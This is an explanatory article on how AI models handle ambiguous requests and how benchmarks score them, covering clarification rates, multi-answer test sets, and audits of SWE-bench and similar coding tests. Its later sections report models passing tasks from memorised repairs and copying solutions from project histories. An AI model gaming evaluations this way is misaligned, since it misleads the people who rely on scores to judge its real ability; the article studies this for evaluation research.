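A model can list the possible readings of a request and answer each one instead of asking which was meant. Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. Given a film database and the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers, and label each one.

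The training used reinforcement learning with two rewards. For an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of the known right answers that the model lists. For a clear request, it is the share of the listed answers that are right. A model that lists three answers to a question with one right answer therefore gets a reward of at most 1/3, which discourages padding the list. Training requires only the right answers, not descriptions of the possible interpretations.

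After training, the model found every known reading for 74.1% of ambiguous database requests. With instructions alone, it did so for 3.8%, and a far larger Qwen model did so for 18.3%. Sampling the model several times was less effective at recovering the readings, which is consistent with the earlier finding that sampled programs often share one interpretation. In a check of 60 examples, human annotators judged that about nine in ten of the stated readings matched the answers given with them.

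The trained model gets some clear requests wrong by adding readings nobody needs. In a test of questions about a passage, it did this so often that only 40.7% of its answers to unambiguous questions were right. For database requests, the figure was 74.7%. Saparina and Lapata consider extra readings preferable to a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake. That seems reasonable for short answers, which take seconds to skip. It is less practical if each reading needs an hour of work, and it doesn't help an agent decide which files to delete.

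### What records of use show

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models ask in practice. It used GPT-4o-mini to label messages from WildChat and from Bing Chat, a chatbot that also ran on OpenAI models. The models clarified in 2% of their turns, and users in 6% of theirs.

This is weaker evidence than it appears that models ask too little, because users and assistants have different roles. In MultiWOZ, which the study included for comparison, people play the assistant for tasks such as booking a hotel, and they also clarified in only 2% of turns. The normal rate also varies with the activity. Ivanova and colleagues cite research that puts clarifications at about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions.

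The labels add some uncertainty, because when Shaikh and colleagues labelled messages themselves, much of their early disagreement was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, which seeks additional information. The difference is clearer in how often assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which the models did in 45% of turns and the human assistants in 5%. A long answer may sometimes serve the purpose of a clarifying question by covering several things the user might have meant. Problems also tended to persist. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening messages signalled a problem, for instance by restating an earlier request, and after such a message the user's next one did so 30% of the time.

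Coding agents ask more often, at least on hard tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company, on the most complex tasks the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. These rates aren't comparable with the 2% for chatbots because the tasks and definitions differ.

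Claude classified 13% of its own stops as clarifying a vague or incomplete request and 35% as offering a choice between approaches. Among users' interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, so Claude had probably gone ahead in some cases where it should have asked. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

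Logs of real use can't show whether a model guessed what the user meant, because they record what users typed and not what they wanted. If someone asks how long the bridge is, is told the length of the Pont Neuf and leaves, the log looks the same whichever bridge they meant. Corrections reveal only the wrong guesses that users notice and report.

Unnecessary questions are just as hard to count. If a model asks whenever it has a 30% chance of being wrong, 70% of the answers will confirm what it would have guessed. Those questions look pointless in a log, but the model was right to ask them if a mistake would have been serious enough. Researchers could learn more by asking users soon afterwards what they had wanted.

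## Test sets that record several acceptable answers

The builders of a test set can have annotators write down every answer that a reasonable person might want, instead of asking users what they wanted. The results depend on whether the annotators find those answers and on how the evaluator scores a partial list.

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to 14,042 questions from Natural Questions, an older test set of questions that people had typed into Google. One seemingly clear question asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, but Wikipedia dates the London premiere to 4 November 2001 and the cinema release to 16 November. AmbigQA pairs each date with a version of the question that has only that answer. More than half of the development and test questions had several answers.

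Crowd workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and, for each one, made the smallest edit to the question that would make it the only answer. For the development and test questions, two workers did this separately and a third corrected or combined their lists. The first two workers' lists often differed, with an F1 of 60.8 when scored against each other, where 100 means identical lists. On a sample of 50 corrected lists, the F1 between the workers and the researchers was 89.0.

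Writing out every reading is impractical for some sentences. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a collection in which one sentence in 20 has at least 650,000 possible analyses. Its test set, AmbiEnt, therefore records only how the readings affect what follows from a sentence. Each of the 1,645 items pairs two sentences, and the annotator decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. An item therefore needs at most three labels, however many readings its sentences have. "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car" if the speaker is breaking bad news, but leaves it open if the speaker is only worried. The item stores both labels, with a rewritten sentence for each.

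The authors wrote or collected 142 of the items. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, generated the rest, imitating examples on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Two linguistics students labelled each generated item, and the authors merged their annotations. About 35% of all items ended up with more than one label. Four of the authors also labelled the same 50 items. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.65 for "implies", 0.62 for "contradicts" and 0.44 for "leaves open".

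Liu and colleagues also gave ambiguous items to crowd workers, who could choose only one label. The workers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.12 on these items and 0.67 on the rewritten versions, so most of the disagreement had come from the sentences having several readings.

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) has roughly 12,000 items, each with a request and a label marking it as ambiguous or clear, but no answers. Ambiguous items also have a suitable clarifying question. The eight types of ambiguity are unfamiliar names, contradictory examples, words with two meanings, unclear pronouns, and missing details about who, when, where or what. The items come from seven earlier collections, including AmbiBench (whose examples fit two rules) and AmbigQA, and GPT-4 wrote many of the requests and clarifying questions. Four language experts checked each item and a fifth settled disagreements.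 Two of the authors then reviewed 400 items and judged 92.4% of the labels correct. In a separate task, annotators judged whether models' clarifying questions were helpful, and their agreement was above 0.70 (Krippendorff's alpha).

Some of CLAMBER's labels are debatable. It counts "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" as ambiguous and a question about her interests as the right response, but many people would be happy with a list of ideas. The items with unfamiliar names are about invented species, so they test whether a model recognises a name as unfamiliar, which is a different skill from noticing that a request has two readings.

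Models did poorly on all three sets at first. The best system in the AmbigQA paper had an F1 score of 35.9 on all test questions and 26.0 on those with several answers. In 2023, GPT-4 produced acceptable rewrites with the right labels for 32% of AmbiEnt items, while crowd workers endorsed the set's own rewrites and labels for 89.7%. On CLAMBER, GPT-3.5 correctly distinguished ambiguous requests from clear ones 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

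### How much credit a partial list earns

AmbigQA lists three answers to "Where was Snow White and the Huntsman filmed?": Marloes Sands Beach for the beach scenes, Gateholm Island for the castle, and the United Kingdom for the main filming. Suppose a system answers "Marloes Sands Beach" and "Canada". Its precision, the share of its answers that are on the list, is 1/2. Its recall, the share of the list that it gives, is 1/3. F1 combines the two:

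$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \frac12 \times \frac13}{\frac12 + \frac13} = 0.4$$

Other rules give the same output anything from nothing to full marks.

| Rule | What earns credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer | At least one listed answer | 1 |
| Noticing only | Giving two or more answers, right or wrong | 1 |
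| F1 | Listed answers, with a penalty for extras and omissions | 0.4 |
| Coverage | The share of listed answers given | 0.33 |
| Exact set | Every listed answer and nothing else | 0 |

The any-answer rule can raise scores considerably. Min and colleagues found that one system scored 42.2% on the Natural Questions test set when its answer could match any stored answer, and 31.1% when it had to match the first. The "noticing only" rule comes from *What Is a Clarification?*, which finds that a model can correctly treat a question as ambiguous and still list the wrong answers.

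A stricter version of F1 also requires the system to state the condition under which each answer holds, by rewriting the question. If the system gives $m$ answers and the test set lists $n$, answer $i$ earns $c_i$, which is 0 for an unlisted answer and otherwise a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the rewritten question matches the stored one. Precision is then $\sum c_i / m$ and recall is $\sum c_i / n$. If the rewritten question for Marloes Sands Beach scores 0.5, precision is 1/4, recall is 1/6, and F1 falls to 0.2.

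Min and colleagues measure the match by comparing the words that each rewrite adds to the original question or removes from it. Copying the question therefore scores zero, but a good rewrite can also lose marks for using different words. One system gave both dates stored in the test set for the founding of New York, 1624 and 1664, and attached sensible conditions. It scored 1.00 on the answers alone but 0.67 with the conditions included.

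Coverage suits long answers that explain several readings. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, use it to score answers on ASQA, a test that asks for one summary of all the answers to a question. They also measure how well the summary distinguishes the readings. On coverage alone, a summary that mixed the right answers with wrong ones would still score well.

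The right scoring rule depends on why a question has several answers. "Pont Neuf" is a perfect reply to "Name a bridge in Paris", but its F1 is only 0.17 if the test set lists 11 bridges. Accepting any listed answer is too lenient for "How long is the bridge?", because a model can get full marks by guessing which bridge is meant without saying so. A test set that contains both kinds of question therefore needs to record the kind of each question.

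### What the newer scores measure

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 575 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 63.5% when matching any one of the accepted answers was enough. When researchers asked about each interpretation in a separate, clear question, the model got all of them right for only 21.4% of the original questions. This lower score reflects gaps in the model's knowledge rather than a failure to notice the ambiguity.

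Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't mention it. When asked whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous ones as ambiguous, but also 51.8% of the clear ones, so it was not very good at telling them apart. The evidence that models don't mention ambiguity is stronger. When told to answer the questions, none of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous ones, although a prompt that requests an answer discourages asking.

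In October 2026, *What Is a Clarification?* reported an F1 of 46.9 for GPT-5.5 when the model listed all plausible answers to AmbigQA questions in a single reply. This isn't directly comparable with the 35.9 from 2020, because the newer study leaves out answers that the model can't give reliably even when the question states which meaning is intended. For example, the snake in *The Jungle Book* has a different voice actor in the 1967 and 2016 films, and a model that can reliably name only the 1967 actor can get full marks by naming him. This is a fair test of whether a model gives the answers it can reliably produce, but a user who meant the 2016 film would still get the wrong name.

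### Missing answers and unlikely readings

GPT-5.5's F1 rose to 68.5 on AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 questions that the same researchers corrected by hand. Nearly all the questions came from AmbigQA, where they had found missing readings, wrong answers and several rewrites that led to the same answer. The researchers also chose clearly ambiguous questions, so better answer lists may not explain the whole increase.

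Some of the readings they rejected would occur to few users. For "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?", AmbigQA includes the first woman to do so, although the question doesn't mention women. For "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", it lists versions from three different dates. AmbigQA's instructions told workers to replace a question that depends on the date with versions for up to three recent events before 2018.

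A list can also treat different levels of detail as competing answers. Marloes Sands Beach and Gateholm Island are both in Wales, so "the United Kingdom" correctly answers all three readings of the Snow White question, yet it has a recall of only 1/3.

When annotators miss an acceptable answer, a model that gives it is marked down. Suppose a question has three right answers and the annotators found two. A model that gives only those two has an F1 of 1, while one that gives all three has a precision of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. As models give more right answers that the annotators missed, this error becomes a larger part of the score. More annotators would help, but it isn't obvious how many are enough. In AmbigQA, one worker annotated each training question and three annotated each development question. Several answers were recorded for 47% of the training questions and 51% of the development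 questions.

### Lists computed from a database

Newer test sets avoid some of this work by computing the answers. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, to build 3,600 questions, half of which contain an ambiguous name. One question is which films were directed by cast members of *City of God*. Two films have that title, one from 2002 and one from 2011, so a program looks up the cast of each and then the films those people directed. The ambiguous questions have 10.3 answers each on average.

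GPT-5, with a search tool, had a precision of 0.91 on the ambiguous questions but a recall of 0.48, and it gave the exact set of answers for only 13% of them. Most of its failures involved answers that never appeared in the documents it retrieved, so the test measures thorough searching as well as attention to ambiguity. The computed lists are only as complete as Wikidata, and they include every item that shares a name, whether or not anyone would mean it. One question compares *Sleepless in Seattle* with "Americano", which could be a 2011 film or a 1916 one.

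Requests to a database allow a stricter check. A model translates the request into SQL, a language for querying databases, and software runs the query and compares the result with the stored results. *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example "Show German books", which could mean books by German authors or from German publishers. The paper's goal is to produce every valid query, which is a coverage rule.

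*Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) describes two widely used sets of such requests. AmbiQT takes existing databases and adds duplicates, such as a "performer" column beside a "singer" column. If the two columns hold the same data, the choice between them makes no difference to the user. AMBROSIA's questions were written by people, and its test set has about 1,000 ambiguous questions and 2,000 readings. According to *Probing Ambiguity* (2026), AMBROSIA's readings return different results, so choosing the wrong one matters. In the October 2026 study, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 52.0 on 96 of AMBROSIA's requests and found the exact set of readings for 11.5% of them. These scores again count only the readings it could handle when they were spelled out.

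*ARCS* (2026) objects that the earlier database sets have at most one ambiguity per question, a few fixed patterns and artificial databases. Its test scores a model's choice of reading separately from the model's skill at writing SQL, which distinguishes a model that understands the request but writes a faulty query from one that misunderstands the request.

### Simulated users instead of full lists

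If a model can find out which reading the user wants, it doesn't have to list them all. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) turns AmbigQA and nvBench 2.0 (a set of ambiguous requests for charts) into conversations. A simulated user has one reading in mind and objects if the model assumes another. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received no hint that the requests were ambiguous. They tended to answer immediately, and on nvBench 2.0 they made at least one wrong assumption in most conversations.

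*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) varies how the simulated user behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall accuracy of 74.8% at deciding when to ask for clarification, but its scores for different kinds of user ranged from 35.6% to 96.1%. An average over simulated users therefore depends heavily on the mix of users the researchers chose.

### Requests with no complete list

Neither annotators nor a database can list every acceptable answer to "Write a poem about a bridge". *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) leaves clear but open-ended requests out of its scoring of responses for this reason. Any list of good poems would be only a sample, and a new poem written by a model would match none of them. AmbiEnt can accommodate huge numbers of readings because they lead to only three labels, but poems have no equivalent labels.

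Evaluators can instead list requirements that any acceptable poem must meet, such as being about a bridge. The list can also be incomplete, and a poem that breaks a requirement the annotators didn't think of will pass.

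## Audits of benchmarks that accept one answer

A benchmark that has only one stored answer, or one set of tests, for an item may reject an acceptable output. Several research groups have audited popular benchmarks to find out how often this happens.

### Questions with a single stored answer

Huang and colleagues audited four sets of questions: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and FRAMES. They took 1,000 questions from each of the first three and all 824 from FRAMES, and had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, label each question as fully specified or underspecified. It labeled 15.9% of the questions from TriviaQA as underspecified, and 53.4% of those from FRAMES. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, which usually include enough detail. In every set, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored significantly lower on the questions labeled underspecified.

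The question "Who is the richest club in the championship?" doesn't specify the competition, the year, or whether "richest" refers to a club's revenue or its owner's wealth. A rewritten version asks which club in the English Premier League generated the highest revenue, based on the most recent financial reports. This specifies the competition and the meaning of "richest" but not the year, so a correct answer could stop matching the stored one when new reports come out.

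To test whether missing details caused the low scores, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini rewrite the flagged questions so that the stored answer would be beyond dispute. Each model then answered the questions the other had rewritten. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure word overlap between the model's answer and the stored one.

| Question set | GPT-4o, original → rewritten (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original → rewritten (%) |
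|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 38.8 → 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 41.2 → 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 76.0 → 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 37.1 → 46.5 |

Seven of the eight scores rose. The exception may be due to wording, because Gemini's TriviaQA score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% when an LLM judge compared the same answers by meaning. The paper's text gives larger gains than its results table for GPT-4o on HotpotQA and Gemini on FRAMES, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

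The shares of flagged questions are rough because the classifier makes many mistakes. It correctly classified 71% of a set of labelled questions and 77% of a smaller set that a linguist had checked. It flagged less than 23% of TriviaQA, so it must have wrongly flagged less than 23% of the clear questions there. The paper doesn't report the classifier's error rate on any of the four test sets, so the 53.4% for FRAMES could be well above or below the true share.

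The rewriting experiment has a different weakness. The rewriter saw the stored answers, so it could add clues as well as missing context. Given "Name a bridge in Paris" and the stored answer "Pont Neuf", a rewriter might ask for the oldest bridge in Paris, which matches the stored answer but isn't what the person asked. Rewriting some of the clear questions in the same way would have shown how much clues alone help, but Huang and colleagues rewrote only the flagged ones. They describe the results as an upper bound and acknowledge that some rewritten questions may have become too easy. Unclear questions probably cause a good part of these failures, but the experiment doesn't show how large a part.

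### Tests that reject correct code

Programming benchmarks can favor one solution even though they accept any program that passes their tests. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real repairs to open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before the repair, and changes the code in response. The benchmark then runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own repair. Because the developers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, the tests sometimes depend on its details.

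For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, the description states only that a setting has no effect. The tests require a warning that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the project's developers chose in a discussion the model can't see.

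OpenAI released 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

By early 2026 the best score was 80.9% and rising slowly, so OpenAI examined what was left. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it took the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

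- In 35.5%, the tests enforce details of the code that the description doesn't mention. OpenAI calls these narrow tests.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for extra functions that the description doesn't ask for. OpenAI calls these wide tests.
- The remaining 5.1% have other flaws.

These shares are of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited because o3, a strong model, often failed them, not of all 500. The other 362 are less likely to have tests that reject correct work, since o3 passed them consistently. If none of them is flawed, 82 of the 500 problems are, or 16.4%. That is still higher than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated earlier. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

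One of the flawed problems comes from pylint, a project that checks Python code:

1. The report concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. It asks for the diagrams to use Python's type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds.
2. The developers' own repair put some of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`. The report doesn't mention this name.
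3. The test file starts by importing `get_annotation`.
4. If a model's solution uses a different name, or has no separate function for this, the import fails and the tests stop before they check a single diagram.

A model could therefore produce exactly the diagrams the report asked for and still fail. This is the same mistake as accepting only "Pont Neuf" as an answer to "Name a bridge in Paris", but it is harder to see because the benchmark appears to check what the program does.

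The wide tests include a case from sympy, a mathematics library. The developers fixed three separate problems in one function, but the task describes only the last. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

### Passing from memory

A model can pass these tests if it saw the fix during training. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and so are their release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, need a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A programmer with only the description and the old code would have had little reason to choose that name.

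OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to elicit memorized content from other models. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced the details of one repair, including the line numbers. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the effect on scores is unknown.

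Memorisation can inflate scores on any public benchmark, but flawed tests increase the effect. A capable model can solve a sound task without having seen the repair, but on the pylint task it would have to guess a name. If exposure to the repairs alone decided which models passed the 82 flawed problems, the scores of two equally skilled models could differ by as much as 16 points. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

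### Similar flaws in the replacement

The recommendation lasted five months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed:

| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
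|---|---|---|
| AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five experienced engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. These percentages cover the whole public set, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is the minimum of 16.4%, not the 59.4%. The public-set percentages could be too low, because neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. They could also be too high, because engineers may be more likely to find fault with a task if they know it looked suspicious, although OpenAI had them form a judgment before they saw the filter's analysis.

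*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a somewhat lower figure than OpenAI's. It reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, some because the tests require the original developers' exact class names. OpenAI's count also includes tasks that are too easy to pass because the tests hardly check the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

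Because some flaws raise scores and others lower them, adding 30 points to a score or dividing it by 0.7 doesn't correct it. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. It may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

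Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how unstated names affect results on another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 have a test that depends on a name or file path that the description doesn't give and an agent couldn't infer. Units of code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. The units with such a test might also have been harder in other ways, so Ding took the reference solutions, which pass by design, and withheld one hidden name at a time. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled.

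Despite this, removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of the agents. A flawed benchmark can apparently still show which agent is better while misstating how much work each can do. Such a benchmark is somewhat useful to a buyer choosing between two products, but less so to someone deciding whether an agent can be left to fix bugs alone. The ranking isn't perfectly fair, since the affected tests favour agents that reproduce the original names.

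The share of tasks affected seems to depend heavily on how a benchmark's builders wrote the descriptions. Ding checked four more benchmarks and found that a third or more of the tasks were affected where the descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summary, but almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

### Tests that accept too much

Tests can also pass work that the person wouldn't accept. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers (the developers who decide what goes into a project) to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke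 other code or didn't solve the problem. Human contributors can normally revise their work after feedback, but the agents, the latest of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not.

The maintainers, who did not know who had written each change, approved only 68% of a sample of human repairs that the projects had already merged. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. After the adjustment, the scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones.

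METR found much less evidence that tests reject valid changes, the error that worried OpenAI. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. The two results can be reconciled. One problem in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. METR's sample also included weaker models, whose changes often fail because they are wrong, whereas OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so flawed tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

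*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests separately for the kind of requirement maintainers raise in review. Of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke a constraint taken from real review comments.

The problem is worse for tasks where a program can check only a small part of what matters. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, define an ill-defined task as one whose goals, constraints or criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or subjective, so there is no fixed standard for whether an output succeeds. They examine IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow instructions. In one item, the model must write a story that includes some conversation and uses the letter i no more than twice. The scoring program only counts the letter, so a one-letter reply passes. Zhou and Shbita also scored a hypothetical model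 that answers "AAA" to every prompt. It got 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Zhou and Shbita's second case is turning a written description into a diagram of messages between parts of a system. Many diagrams can be right, so they scored syntax, logic, completeness and error handling separately. When they added worked examples to the prompt, the logic score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 67.71 to 80.58, but its combined score fell. A developer who saw only the combined score would not have known that the examples fixed one problem while making another worse. Zhou and Shbita recommend using a program to check whatever a rule can settle, such as whether the diagram's code is valid, and using LLM judges only for narrow questions about the rest.

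### Grading by what a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainer lists the requirements that would block a merge and gives weights to less important ones, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocking requirement scores zero.

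Two of the method's checks directly address tests that reject correct code. Whoever writes a task must also write a valid solution that differs from the reference and confirm that it passes. On the pylint task, this would probably have exposed the flaw immediately, because a solution without `get_annotation` fails at the import. For complex tasks, a language model also adjusts the tests to match the names in each submission before they run. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses an agent to write tests that suit each solution. Adapting tests in either way makes the score depend on another model's judgment, and a careless adjustment could let buggy code pass.

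A simpler fix is to put every required name in the description. Snorkel AI cites a SWE-Bench Pro description that runs to 6,008 characters and contains about 39 names and other pieces of code. This much detail makes strict tests fairer, but few people write requests like that, and an agent that needs it may do badly with a normal request.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more weight on requirements that the request leaves out. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both. Tests for such requirements may resemble the wide tests that OpenAI criticised, but a competent contributor could infer these requirements from the request and the code, unlike the name `get_annotation`.

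Some requirements fall between these two cases. One FrontierCode task requires a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line of longer warnings and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocking requirement because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the change and tidied it up afterwards. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of repairs that had already been merged, so a benchmark based on one maintainer's standards will reject some work that a colleague would accept.

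When FrontierCode 2.0 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Grok 4.7's score fell much further, from 47.6% to 28.6%. The new tasks also involve larger changes to larger projects, so it is unclear how much of each drop the unstated requirements caused.

Cognition keeps its benchmark tasks private so that models can't memorise them, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as they did SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score should come with a record of what reviewers found and removed, which unstated details the tests require, and a second score on the cleaner tasks if some are known to be flawed. OpenAI released its developers' labels for every task it screened in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it didn't publish task-by-task labels from either of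 its 2026 audits. Other researchers therefore can't rescore their models on the sound tasks or check the engineers' judgments. For a private benchmark, the company could give an outside group access to the tasks and publish only the group's findings.

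## How well automatic scores track meaning

A reference answer is only useful if the scoring method can tell whether an output means the same thing. Suppose the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932". One model answers "The bridge opened in 1923", which is wrong, and another answers "It was first used in 1932", which is right. Scores that compare words give neither answer any credit or give the wrong one more:

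| Score | "The bridge opened in 1923" | "It was first used in 1932" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE (single words) | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Exact match accepts an output only if it is the same string as a reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects any correct answer worded differently from the references. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English documents and another on Spanish translations of them, so the two should know roughly the same facts. At 1 billion parameters, the English model scored 7.0% on Natural Questions and the Spanish one 4.8%. Both scored about 9% when the references included more wordings and the prompts included worked examples.

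Token F1 measures precision and recall over words instead of whole answers. The right answer has six words and shares only "in" and "1932" with the five-word reference. Its precision is therefore 2/6 and its recall 2/5, which gives an F1 of 0.36. The wrong answer matches four of the reference's five words, missing only the year.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference. The right answer in this example scores zero because it shares no run of three words. ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, measures how much of the reference the output contains. The example is unfavourable to such scores, but Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) also note in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that they correlate only weakly with human judgments.

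Embedding similarity compares lists of numbers that a model computes from each text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It can recognise a paraphrase, but it can also give a high score to two sentences that differ only in a year. Style affects the score too. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (2026), ERNIE 4.5's answers were scored as the least similar to other models' answers because of their wordiness and formatting. When the researchers limited every model to one word, ERNIE's answers were more conventional than average.

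Entailment in both directions requires the output and the reference to imply each other. Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, uses this test to group sampled answers. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932", the test rejects an output that gives the year as 1923. It should accept "It was first used in 1932", provided the checker interprets "it" as the bridge. However, it also rejects "The bridge opened in March 1932", because the reference doesn't include the month. Requiring only that the output imply the reference would fix this, but it would also accept an output that gives the right year and then adds something false.

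### Checking a score against human graders

To validate a score, evaluators take a sample of outputs and have at least two people grade each one independently. They then compare how often the score matches the human grades to how often the human grades match each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, did this with 90 responses. Its LLM judge agreed with the human graders 86.7% of the time, and the graders agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

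Raw agreement can be misleading. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a scorer that marks everything right agrees with a perfect grader 70% of the time. Scott's π, which Chandak and colleagues use, corrects for this:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

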